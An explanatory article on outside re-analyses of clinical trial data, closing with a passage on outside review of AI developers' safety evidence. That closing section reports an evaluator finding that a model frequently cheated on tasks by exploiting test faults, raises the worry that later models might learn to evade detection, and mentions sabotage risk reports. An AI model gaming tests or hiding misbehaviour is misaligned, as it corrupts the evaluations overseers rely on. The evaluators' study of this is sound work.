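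Another 65 patients left immediately after their week-eight assessment, and the 2001 article did not mention them. The study report listed most of them as stopping because the treatment had not worked. Six of these were placebo patients whose scores were good enough to count as a response.

The article played down serious adverse events by relying on the investigators' opinions. Eleven patients on paroxetine had such events, compared with two on placebo, but the article noted that investigators considered only one of the 11 related to the drug. The study report shows how unreliable these opinions could be. One investigator, who knew that a suicidal patient was taking placebo, judged the event "definitely related to treatment" because the treatment had failed to help.

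### The reply, and what changed

In their letter, Keller and colleagues accused the re-analysts of bias. Jureidini had worked for lawyers suing GSK, and his co-author David Healy was an expert witness in cases over paroxetine, as both had declared. They also objected that the 93 case report forms were not a random sample, that only one of the two reviewers had MedDRA training, and that neither was blind to the patients' treatment. Le Noury and colleagues state that they did all the coding blind. The non-random choice of forms weakens the count of missing events, but it does not explain the 11 suicidal patients, because the team took that number from the study report.

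More importantly, the letter points to the FDA's earlier analysis of all the trials of SSRIs, paroxetine's class of antidepressant, in young people. It found about twice the risk of suicidality on the drugs as on placebo (risk ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). In Study 329 alone, the increase was not significant. The re-analysis exposed a harm that the original article had obscured, but pooling the trials had already revealed it, and the FDA had warned about paroxetine in young people more than a decade earlier. For that reason, Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* described the 2015 findings as unlikely to change prescribing.

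The journal did not flag the article until 30 September 2025, when it issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers without withdrawing the article. By then a critic named Murgatroyd had sued the journal's publisher, Elsevier, and the academy that owns the journal for selling what he called a fraudulent article, according to Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides* and Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*. A judge later dismissed the suit.

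### A pregnancy drug and a threshold of three points

Doxylamine-pyridoxine, a combination of an antihistamine and vitamin B6, is a common treatment for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. The Canadian company Duchesnay sells it as Diclectin and Diclegis. The FDA approved it based on one placebo-controlled trial, DIC-301, which the investigators reported as a success in 2010. Navindra Persaud, a family doctor in Toronto, asked several organisations for the underlying records. Duchesnay did not reply, the EMA had nothing to provide, and the FDA told him that an answer might take several years.

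Health Canada supplied the study report, including the patient-level data as tables in a PDF, but required a confidentiality agreement. Persaud's team could publish its findings but could not share the data, and Health Canada refused the team's requests to make the data public. The team accepted these terms, although Cochrane and IQWiG had both turned down similar ones. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis must therefore apply to Health Canada separately. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* (Persaud, Meaney and colleagues, 2018) reported the re-analysis in January 2018, eight years after the first article on the trial.

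The trial randomised 280 women and scored their symptoms from 3 (none) to 15. According to the study report, the company had expected the drug to beat placebo by 3 points. The 2010 article left this figure out and justified the number of participants differently. The actual difference after two weeks was at most a quarter of the expected one.

| How the analysis treated missing scores | Drug's advantage in points (95% confidence interval) | P value |
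|---|---|---|
| Used each woman's last recorded score (the planned main analysis) | 0.73 (0.21 to 1.25) | 0.006 |
| Included only women with complete data | 0.38 (−0.08 to 0.84) | 0.107 |
| Included only women who had followed the protocol | 0.53 (0.05 to 1.02) | 0.032 |
| Four statistical models that the team added | 0.31 to 0.54 | 0.071 to 0.203 |

The 2010 article gave only the first of these analyses. That method can favor the drug when symptoms improve on their own and more people leave the placebo group than the drug group. Suppose the drug is useless, every woman's score would fall to 4 by the end, and those who leave early have a score of 7 when they leave. Final scores were missing for 23% of the women analysed in the drug group and 31% of those in the placebo group. Using their last recorded scores instead would give group averages of about 4.7 and 4.9, and the useless drug would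 appear to help by about a quarter of a point.

But leaving those women out can bias the result in the opposite direction. If women left the placebo group because they still felt sick, an analysis of the rest will understate the drug's benefit. Persaud and colleagues acknowledge that no method of handling missing data is perfect. They write in their abstract that the difference was not significant with other approaches, but it was significant in their own analysis of women who followed the protocol.

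Persaud and colleagues also treat the 3-point figure as the smallest benefit worth having, but the company's plan called it an "expected difference", which is not necessarily the same thing. They support their reading with a trial of ginger whose threshold was equivalent to about 3 points, and another that used 2 points on a different 13-point scale.

Even so, a 3-point benefit was impossible by the last day. Women still reporting in the placebo group then had an average score of 4.2, only 1.2 points above the bottom of the scale, so even a perfect drug could not have beaten placebo by 3 points. Using that threshold therefore makes the drug look worse than a fairer one would. This does not show that the drug is effective. If most women feel almost well after two weeks without it, a benefit of less than one point may not be worth taking a tablet for.

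The study report also showed that the investigators had changed the secondary outcomes. Only one of the 11 planned outcomes, general well-being, significantly favoured the drug. The 2010 article reported well-being, one other planned outcome and two favourable outcomes that the company had not planned. In a 2016 letter, the investigators presented well-being as a primary outcome and maintained that the trial supported the drug.

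Persaud's team found no important difference in harms between the groups, though they did find a miscarriage in the placebo group that the company had not recorded as an adverse event. The trial was too short to assess birth defects, which other researchers have studied.

The FDA had known about most of these problems when it approved the drug. Its public review described the planned analyses that showed no significant benefit. The agency called the improvement small, but noted that no other approved treatment existed. Health Canada's 2016 review concluded that the trial's results were "not definitive". Doctors were still commonly prescribing the drug in 2018, when Persaud and colleagues called for new guidelines. They had shown that the evidence for a worthwhile benefit was weak, although their estimate of the effect matched the one the investigators had published.

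A year earlier, Persaud had used the RIAT approach on an older version of the same drug. *8-Way Randomized Controlled Trial of Doxylamine, Pyridoxine and Dicyclomine* (Zhang and Persaud, 2017) presents information from a 1970s trial that had enrolled 2,308 women at 14 American clinics and had never appeared in a journal.

### PLATO and the disputed heart attacks

The dispute over ticagrelor (Brilinta or Brilique) is about whether the trial data are accurate. AstraZeneca's PLATO trial compared the drug with clopidogrel, a cheaper medicine that also prevents blood clots, in 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. In 2009 the investigators reported that 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke or died from vascular causes within a year, against 11.7% on clopidogrel. Among American patients, however, the risk was 27% higher on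 ticagrelor.

AstraZeneca attributed the American result to high doses of aspirin. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, rejected that explanation in a 2011 review and recommended against approval. He called the application the worst he had seen for completeness and for the company's answers to requests, but his superiors approved the drug. The FDA had been more cautious than outside readers about Tamiflu, but in this case some of the sharpest criticism came from the agency's own staff, and outsiders later built on it.

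The most persistent outside critic of the PLATO trial is Victor Serebruany, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University. He obtained trial datasets from the FDA, asked investigators around the world to check their records, and in 2012 sued AstraZeneca on the government's behalf. The US Department of Justice opened an investigation in 2013 and closed it in August 2014. A spokesperson later said the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the suit. The trial's leaders took the decision as vindication.

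In December 2024 the *BMJ* published its own investigation, *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024). The journal had verified Serebruany's datasets through a freedom of information request. The datasets listed events both as the hospitals reported them and as a central committee later classified them. The committee was not supposed to know which drug a patient had taken.

| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
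|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the hospitals | 504 | 548 | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| After the committee's review | 504 | 593 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) |

The ratios assume groups of equal size. On this rough calculation, ticagrelor's advantage in heart attacks became statistically significant only after the committee's review. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, by critics of the trial, makes a similar argument about the trial's overall benefit. Trials use such committees because hospitals misclassify events, so a change in the totals is not suspicious in itself. A net increase of 45 in one group and none in the other is harder to explain if the members were truly blinded.

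Doshi also found 20 deaths whose cause the committee could not agree on, 17 of them in the clopidogrel group. For six of these, the final classification reversed the hospital's on whether the death counted towards the primary outcome, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor. If each change had been equally likely to favour either drug, all six would favour the same drug about once in 32 times. The pattern deserves an explanation, but six deaths are too few to have produced the overall result.

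The published article counted 905 deaths, while an internal company report listed 983. Of the 78 deaths missing from the article, 33 had occurred after the follow-up period, and the company had learned of the other 45 after the patients withdrew their consent. An intention-to-treat analysis should have included these 45, but omitting them would change the comparison between the drugs only if they were unevenly divided between the treatment groups. The *New England Journal of Medicine* did not dispute the error. Its editor doubted that correcting a 15-year-old article would affect practice, though he said he would try to contact the authors.

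Some records of individual deaths were also disputed. The FDA's data listed four deaths at a site in South East Asia, but an investigator there was almost certain that none of its patients had died. The data attributed one Canadian death to cancer, but a cardiologist who had seen the trial records told Doshi that it was clearly vascular.

Critics also point out that AstraZeneca monitored most trial sites itself. In the four countries where only outside firms did the monitoring, including the United States and Russia, ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel. Two statisticians found no reason to suspect that monitoring had affected the results, but they did not directly compare all the sites monitored by the company with all those monitored by others. Their article did not disclose that its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician. Carroll told Doshi that such a comparison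 "makes absolutely no sense" and that he had sold his financial interests in the company before submitting the article. The critics noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and in a trial across 43 countries, the results in a few will differ by chance.

AstraZeneca said it had "nothing to add" to its 2014 statement. The leaders of the trial and the committee did not answer Doshi's questions, though the trial's co-chairs had earlier accused critics of cherry-picking data. In January 2025 two Swedish researchers, Erik Grönqvist and Jonathan Siverskog, defended the drug in a response to the *BMJ*, which Uppsala University announced in *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025). A natural experiment compares patients whose treatment differed for reasons unrelated to their health.

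Later trials have mostly failed to reproduce PLATO's benefit. In an AstraZeneca-funded trial of mostly Japanese patients, 9.0% of those on ticagrelor had a primary-outcome event, compared with 6.3% of those on clopidogrel. Eric Bates, who co-wrote the American guidelines that recommend ticagrelor, sees no reason to challenge PLATO itself. He thinks the benefit has shrunk because stents and other care have improved. If he is right, PLATO was accurate but no longer applies to today's patients. He has called for a reappraisal of the guidelines.

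In 2025 the *BMJ* extended its investigation to two smaller studies of ticagrelor's effect on platelets, the blood cells that form clots. AstraZeneca had used these studies to support its application, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta*. Cardiovascular Business' *New report raises questions about data* says that details published in *Circulation* did not match the data at the FDA, and that one listed co-author denied taking part. AstraZeneca told Serebruany that it had examined his concerns about the methods and found nothing, according to DocCheck's *Ticagrelor zu gut um wahr zu sein*, a German article for doctors. DocCheck called for an urgent review of the drug but warned that it could take time, and advised doctors to consider alternatives in the meantime.

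The two *BMJ* investigations have cast doubt on ticagrelor's superiority without disproving it. Critics and defenders still disagree about whether the committee was biased, why the American results differed and how far PLATO's results apply to current patients. A new, properly blinded committee could answer the first question by reviewing the original patient records behind the 45 added heart attacks and the disputed deaths.

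## How often re-analysis leaves a conclusion standing, and the case against open dossiers

Outsiders who confirm a trial's published conclusion have little new to report, so confirmations like the one for diclofenac rarely become as well known as the disputes over paroxetine or ticagrelor. To estimate how often re-analysis changes a conclusion, researchers therefore have to choose the trials before anyone knows the results of the re-analysis.

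### Re-analyses already in print

In *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014) searched the Medline index of medical journals for published articles that used a trial's individual participant data to ask its original question again. They found 37 re-analyses, and 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat.

Nine of the 13 concluded that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different ones, and only one that they should treat fewer. The outsiders who re-examined Tamiflu, reboxetine and paroxetine had mostly argued for less use. The difference may arise because entirely independent researchers carried out only five of the 37 re-analyses. Investigators who return to their own trial often have something new to try. Eighteen re-analyses used a different statistical approach, and 12 defined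 or measured the outcome differently. Investigators also have little reason to publish a second article that repeats the first, so 35% is probably higher than the rate for trials in general.

Four re-analyses reversed the direction of the effect, two changed its size and four altered its statistical significance. These changes account for at most ten of the 13 re-analyses that reached a new conclusion, so at least three differed from the original only in interpretation.

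In Stanford University's announcement of the findings, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, Conger (2014) wrote that re-analysis could change the conclusions of up to a third of published trials. The study does not support that claim, because the 35% refers to 37 re-analyses that somebody had chosen to do and publish, whereas researchers have conducted hundreds of thousands of randomised trials.

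### Trials chosen in advance

Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, started with the trials instead. The *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* had made data sharing a condition of publishing a trial, and the team took all the eligible trials submitted under those rules and published between 2013 and 2016. By coincidence, there were also 37 of these.

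The researchers had hoped to get usable data for more than 80% of the 37 trials but got it for 17 (46%). They reproduced every primary result for 14 of these, found errors in two that did not change the conclusions, and could not repeat the analysis for the last because the article did not explain its methods well enough.

One of the errors was in a trial of brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide. The investigators had treated repeated attempts by the same person as unrelated, which can make a result look more precise than it is. Correcting this left the hazard ratio (similar to a risk ratio, but it takes account of when events happen) at 0.17 and widened the confidence interval only slightly, from 0.07–0.46 to 0.06–0.49.

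This was a narrow test. Naudet's team mostly worked from cleaned and coded data, repeated the analysis described in each article and looked only at primary outcomes. They could detect calculation errors, but they could not have found a suicide attempt coded as "emotional lability" or a trial that nobody had published. The pregnancy drug trial that Persaud's team re-analysed would probably have passed, because that team got the same main figure as the investigators. The sample also included few company trials; 26 of the 37 had no industry sponsorship.

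Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, applied a stricter test. They drew 62 trials at random from 292 main trials that companies had used to get drugs approved in Europe. The researcher re-analysing them had each trial's protocol and patient data but not its study report, journal article or statistical analysis plan, so he had to work out for himself how to analyse the trial.

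The team obtained data for only 10 of the 62 trials, after a median wait of 253 days. The re-analysis supported the original conclusion for all 23 primary outcomes in these trials, although for seven of them the researcher first had to compare his analysis plan with the company's. None of the ten trials had switched its primary outcome. However, one article, on the antidepressant esketamine, presented a failed trial too favourably. The higher dose had not beaten placebo, so the protocol ruled out a formal test of the lower dose. The article nevertheless gave a P value of 0.027 for the lower dose and described the trial as supportive evidence.

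| Study | How the trials were selected | Number | With usable data | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Re-analyses found in journals | 37 | 37 | 13 |
| Naudet and colleagues | All eligible trials under two journals' sharing rules | 37 | 17 | 0, with one impossible to check |
| Siebert and colleagues | Random sample of trials behind European approvals | 62 | 10 | 0 |

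Across the last two studies, researchers could check 26 trials, and every conclusion held up. If 11% of trials with shared data had a conclusion that would fail such a check, a sample of 26 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below about 11%.

The failure rate could be much higher among trials whose data were not shared. Suppose that 20 of 100 trials have conclusions that would not survive re-analysis. If owners share the data for only 2 of those 20 trials and for 40 of the other 80, a researcher would find 2 failures among 42 trials, or just under 5%, when the true rate is 20%.

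Some evidence suggests that trials with shared data are better than others. AusDoc's *Why don’t studies publish the raw data for experts to scrutinise?* describes a study of 265 trials on inducing labour. Those with shared data were more likely to report consistent results and to meet criteria for trustworthiness, such as registration before the trial began. But a refusal to share data is weak evidence against a trial. The most common reason companies gave Siebert's team for refusing was that an extension of the trial was still running, which may have nothing to do with the result.

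### Adding the missing results to meta-analyses

Re-analysing single trials cannot reveal publication bias. Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012), in *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, looked for it by adding unpublished trial results from FDA files to published meta-analyses and recalculating them. They studied drugs that the FDA had approved in 2001 and 2002, using systematic reviews with matching outcomes and comparison treatments.

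In the re-analysis by Hart's team, the estimated benefit rose about as often as it fell, whereas the published literature had exaggerated the benefit of every antidepressant Turner studied. A reader who knows only that some results are missing therefore cannot correct for them by applying a standard discount. Hart's team could study only drugs that already had a suitable meta-analysis, and counting rises and falls does not show how large they were. FDA reviews also mainly cover trials done before approval, so later unpublished trials could have changed the results again.

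*Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* reports even less change. Its researchers added 29 trials, some of which tested treatments other than drugs, to meta-analyses in 20 reviews. In the five meta-analyses that used risk ratios, the new ratio was on average 1.00 times the old one (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.01). The other 15 used average scores, which also hardly changed. But the reviews had typically missed only one or two trials each, and journals had published 11 of the 29 before the reviewers searched.

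How much missing trials matter depends partly on their weight in the pooled analysis. Suppose the known trials give a risk ratio of 0.80 and the missing ones show no effect. If the missing trials carry 10% of the weight, which was the median in the register study, the pooled ratio becomes 0.82. If they carry 74%, which was the share of reboxetine patients whose data had not been adequately published, it becomes 0.94.

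### One set of records, two teams

Most re-analyses reflect the choices of a single team, but Medtronic gave the patient data for its bone-growth protein, rhBMP-2, to two teams.

Surgeons treat some back problems by fusing vertebrae, traditionally with bone from the patient's own hip. Medtronic sold an alternative called Infuse, a collagen sponge carrying the protein rhBMP-2, which spares the patient hip surgery. From 2006, researchers reported side effects missing from earlier studies. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* recounts that in 2008 the FDA warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used the product in the neck, a use it had not approved. A critical review in 2011 put complication rates at 20 to 70%. Staff of the US Senate's finance committee found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing journal articles by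 its physician consultants.

In August 2011, amid concern that the protein might cause cancer, the company agreed to take part in the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. According to *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, YODA invited applications and chose teams at Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York. The teams agreed on common aims, but each wrote its own protocol. The company therefore did not choose who analysed its data, and readers could compare the two reviews to see how far the result depended on who did the analysis.

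Both teams reported in 2013, and neither found that the protein had a clinically important advantage over a hip graft. The *Narrative Review* describes the two analyses as finding no significant difference in overall success or fusion after 24 months. That fits Oregon's conclusions better than York's, because York found that the protein made fusion more likely, although it reduced pain by too little to matter to patients. Oregon also found a higher risk of cancer with the protein at 24 months, though from few cases, while York judged the cancer evidence inconclusive.

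The Oregon team concluded that the early journal articles had misrepresented both benefits and harms, partly through selective reporting. The release therefore overturned the favourable published account but did not settle whether the protein causes cancer. As with the Cochrane and Dobson analyses of Tamiflu, experts who looked at largely the same trials disagreed most about the rarest outcomes.

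### The regulators' objections

In 2012 *PLoS Medicine* published Doshi's appeal for open study reports together with *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, a reply by Eichler, Abadie and three other regulators. The five worked for the EMA and the French, British and Dutch agencies. They agreed that companies should not be able to treat trial data as commercially confidential, and called the existing restrictions neither desirable nor realistic. But they objected to putting all study reports and patient-level data online without conditions.

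Their first concern was privacy. Someone might publish personal data by accident, or recognise a patient in an anonymised dataset, especially in a trial of a very rare disease. They thought the risk was small and manageable, but warned that editing the files could take a lot of work. Doshi and colleagues also accepted privacy as a valid reason for restrictions and proposed removing identifying details before release.

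Later experience supports both sides. In 2011 Gøtzsche knew of no breach of confidentiality involving anonymised trial data. But three of the 19 datasets that Naudet's team received for the 2018 study contained patients' dates of birth, and one of the three gave their country and postcode as well. Nobody appears to have misused this information, but the investigators who shared it had been careless.

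Removing details to protect patients can also limit re-analysis. In two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the company had deleted body weight, so Siebert and colleagues could not re-analyse a key secondary outcome. But privacy was rarely the stated reason for a refusal. None of the investigators who turned down Naudet's team mentioned it, and it accounted for only one of the 52 trials missing from Siebert's study.

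The regulators' second concern was the outsiders' motives and the quality of their work. Academics may want to advance their careers, defend an earlier position or attract attention, and Eichler and colleagues wrote that "more often than not, ego trumps money". A researcher could run many analyses and publish the one that came out significant. A false alarm might lead patients to refuse a vaccine or stop a medicine they need. The regulators added that even honest independent work can be poor, and cited claims that later evidence did not support, about the lung drug tiotropium and a group of blood pressure drugs.

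To address the fear that critics would pick out convenient results, Doshi and colleagues had proposed requiring researchers to register a protocol before starting. Registration would let readers see when an analyst had departed from the plan, though it would not make anyone impartial.

Rosiglitazone, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug, shows both the value of openness and the regulators' worry. A legal settlement over paroxetine required the company to post its trial results. Outsiders used them in a 2007 meta-analysis of 42 trials, 27 of them unpublished, and reported that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks. Gøtzsche also cites Marciniak, the FDA officer who later opposed ticagrelor. Marciniak read 549 case reports from RECORD, a large trial that the EMA had found reassuring, and found that heart problems were missing. The omissions favoured rosiglitazone by four to one.

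European regulators suspended the drug in 2010. But in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its own restrictions, after a Duke University team re-examined the RECORD trial data and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The 2007 warning was a reasonable response to the evidence then available, and outsiders could not have raised it without the posted results. But experts who closely read the same trial records reached different conclusions, so a re-analysis needs as much checking as the original.

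The dispute over the PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome is closer to what the regulators feared, at least as the trial's investigators describe it. Wilshire and colleagues re-analysed part of the data and reported null results. The investigators replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that the critics had no clear plan of their own, left out one of the four treatment groups and used a scoring method that the final approved plan had replaced.

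They also objected to how the critics had allowed for multiple comparisons. The investigators said that two of the treatments still beat standard medical care until the critics multiplied the P values by five or six, and that multiplying by two would have been appropriate. A P value of 0.015, for example, remains significant when multiplied by two (0.03) but not when multiplied by five (0.075). In Study 329, the re-analysts held the company to the original protocol. Neither the earlier plan nor the later one is always right, so a reader needs to know why the investigators changed it and whether they had already seen results.

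### The conditions they proposed

Eichler and colleagues proposed three conditions for release:

- agreed standards for protecting personal data, which should be adequate but not so strict that they block useful research
- established quality standards for any re-analysis that might lead a regulator to act
- rules of engagement, under which researchers might, for example, have to submit a full analysis plan before receiving data

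The same openness should apply to trials by companies, universities and public funders. The regulators also asked whether outsiders would accept the same kind of inspections that companies undergo.

These conditions are sensible, and the outsiders who re-examined Tamiflu and Study 329 had shared their plans with the companies. Publishing the records also lets others check the outsiders' work, as Hanula's team did with Cochrane's conclusion on Tamiflu and hospital admissions.

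But whoever decides if a plan is good enough can also use the condition to refuse access. Before Siebert's team requested any data, a journal had peer-reviewed their protocol and accepted it in principle. Pfizer still refused one request, citing insufficient scientific merit, while other companies released data for the same project. An independent panel is therefore a better judge than the company whose trial is being re-examined.

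### Trade secrets and cost

Companies have also raised broader commercial concerns. In 2013 the American and European industry associations endorsed data sharing on condition that it protected patients, respected national regulatory systems and maintained incentives to invest in research. A company may fear that a rival will learn from its methods or use its reports to win approval for a copy in another country. The regulators also listed competitive misuse among their objections.

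Doshi and colleagues replied that any real trade secrets should be easy to identify once a drug is on the market. They had found nothing commercially sensitive in the Tamiflu files, which the EMA had released with few deletions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that study reports should be presumed confidential as a class. A company can still ask the EMA to black out particular passages if it can explain how their release would harm it. The EMA also addresses the risk of copying without keeping reports secret, because its terms of use forbid anyone to use published reports to support a rival application.

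Cost is a fairer objection, since someone has to remove patients' details, translate files and explain what each variable means. One academic group asked Naudet's team for £607 to prepare the data from two trials. A large company can easily afford that, but a small university group may have no money left when the trial ends. Old reports of thousands of pages cost far more to prepare. It would be cheaper to plan for release from the start, by asking patients for consent and labelling the data properly.

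### Who can read the reports, and who does

European access to study reports has expanded since the Tamiflu dispute, with interruptions. Anyone can request a report from the EMA, and in September 2023 the agency resumed publishing reports without waiting for requests, starting with those for drugs that contain new active substances. Its 2014 policy also included plans to publish individual participant data, but Siebert and colleagues found in 2022 that the agency had still not set a date for this.

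Canada used to require secrecy but now publishes reports routinely. Doshi refused to sign a confidentiality agreement for reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and HPV vaccines, and in 2018 the Federal Court ruled that Health Canada had been unreasonable to insist on one. Since March 2019 the department has released the clinical information in new drug applications after reaching a decision, and it accepts requests for older files.

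The United States has done the least to open its dossiers. The FDA launched a pilot programme to publish parts of study reports in 2018, posted documents for a single drug and ended the programme in 2020. Outsiders have since depended mainly on the agency's own reviews and on freedom of information requests. However, the FDA re-analyses companies' patient-level data itself, and Siebert's team say the EMA does not.

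Companies and universities also offer patient-level data through online platforms, including YODA. In November 2019 three of these platforms listed about 8,000 trials. Siebert's team identified 88 publications based on the shared data, and only three were re-analyses. One, *Restoring Study 329*, contradicted the original article. Another suggested that the TORCH trial had overestimated its treatment's effect, and the third, of the SMART-AF trial, confirmed the original conclusion. Some people feared that sharing data would lead to many hostile re-analyses, but this has not happened.

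Trial data that researchers promise to share are often unavailable. Naudet, Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, cite a survey of 334 trials whose authors had said in three leading journals that they would share data. Only two had patient data that readers could download from the journal's website. Another 89 were supposed to have data in a repository, but only 17 did, mostly because of embargoes until the product was approved.

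Figures from YODA and a similar platform suggest that nobody has requested most of the available data, and in 2026 *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* still described many shared datasets as underused. Some contain small trials of little interest, and others lack the labels or code that newcomers need. Universities also tend to reward new publications, so researchers have little reason to spend months checking someone else's trial. The trial's owners may not welcome the check either. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of trial investigators were willing to share data for a meta-analysis, but only 73% for a re-analysis.

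## What outside reviewers have found in AI developers' safety evidence

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, which summarises its safety tests. The companies have run most of these tests themselves. Some also publish a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Someone who has only the system card is in much the same position as a doctor who has only the journal article on a drug trial. A few outsiders have seen more, including unredacted internal reports and evaluation transcripts, which are complete records of what a model was given and did in a test run. These outsiders have mostly accepted the developers' main conclusions but found serious weaknesses in the evidence.

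### Reviews of published documents

Anyone can review a system card without the developer's permission. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. These evaluations test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each report gave useful details that the other two left out, so the companies were evidently not working from a common list of what to report, like the one drug companies have had for their study reports since 1995.

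In September 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that this was likely, but pointed out that the conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

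They also suspected that the model's budget in one automated test was too small. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had one million tokens (short pieces of text). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, the human budget was 6 to 15 times as large, though the reviewers' own estimate is 2 to 10 times, and the model could also use a specialised processor. A bigger budget might have raised the model's score, but the reviewers could not tell without results at different budgets, which they asked Anthropic to provide. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, but had not disclosed any such testing for chemical and biological risks.

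### One set of test runs, three results

Outsiders can also test a model themselves. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets outside software use a model. OpenAI also gave METR answers to a questionnaire, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), and a version of the model without some of the usual restrictions.

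METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model often cheated, which made the measurement difficult. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids, and it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

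How evaluators count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 70 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 3 out of 10, or 30%, and a time horizon shorter than 70 hours. Dropping the four cheating runs gives 3 out of 6, or 50%, and a horizon of 70 hours. Counting cheating as success gives 70% and a horizon longer than 70 hours.

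The results METR (2026) published for GPT-5.6 Sol differ even more:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the analysis | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because dropping the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

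A developer could have published any one of these figures without making an arithmetical error, but each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it has not done, although the ability to exploit faults is itself relevant to safety. Dropping the runs removes tasks because of how the model behaved. The Tamiflu analyses had a similar problem because they excluded patients without an antibody rise.

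METR nevertheless judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell below OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this independent assessment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI itself supplied.

METR also took some reassurance from the cheating, because OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour inside the company, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it makes both good and bad test results hard to interpret without access to the company's internal systems.

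METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

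### Errors in the test questions

A benchmark score can also be wrong because the benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automated tests check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped compile the set, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

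Those 82 problems are about 16% of the full set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%. OpenAI had picked problems that models found difficult, so the error rate among the other 362 is probably lower. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores, whereas faulty tests lower them. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which effect is larger.

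In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of its mathematics test, FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest level now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch.

These tests measure ability rather than safety, but developers often argue that a model is safe because it is not yet capable of doing much harm. A test that marks correct answers as wrong makes that argument look stronger than it is. OpenAI and Epoch had the questions and answers because they had helped make the tests. Most outsiders have only a table of scores and cannot find such errors from it, just as the Cochrane reviewers could not judge the pneumonia diagnoses without the blank case report forms.

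### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic has given METR fuller access to its internal safety arguments. METR reviewed safety cases for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025 and for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Both reviews concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a broader risk report.

Anthropic published the sabotage reports with some passages removed. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 gives two grounds for removing text, that it would make misuse easier or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic asked METR to read the full versions and comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate.

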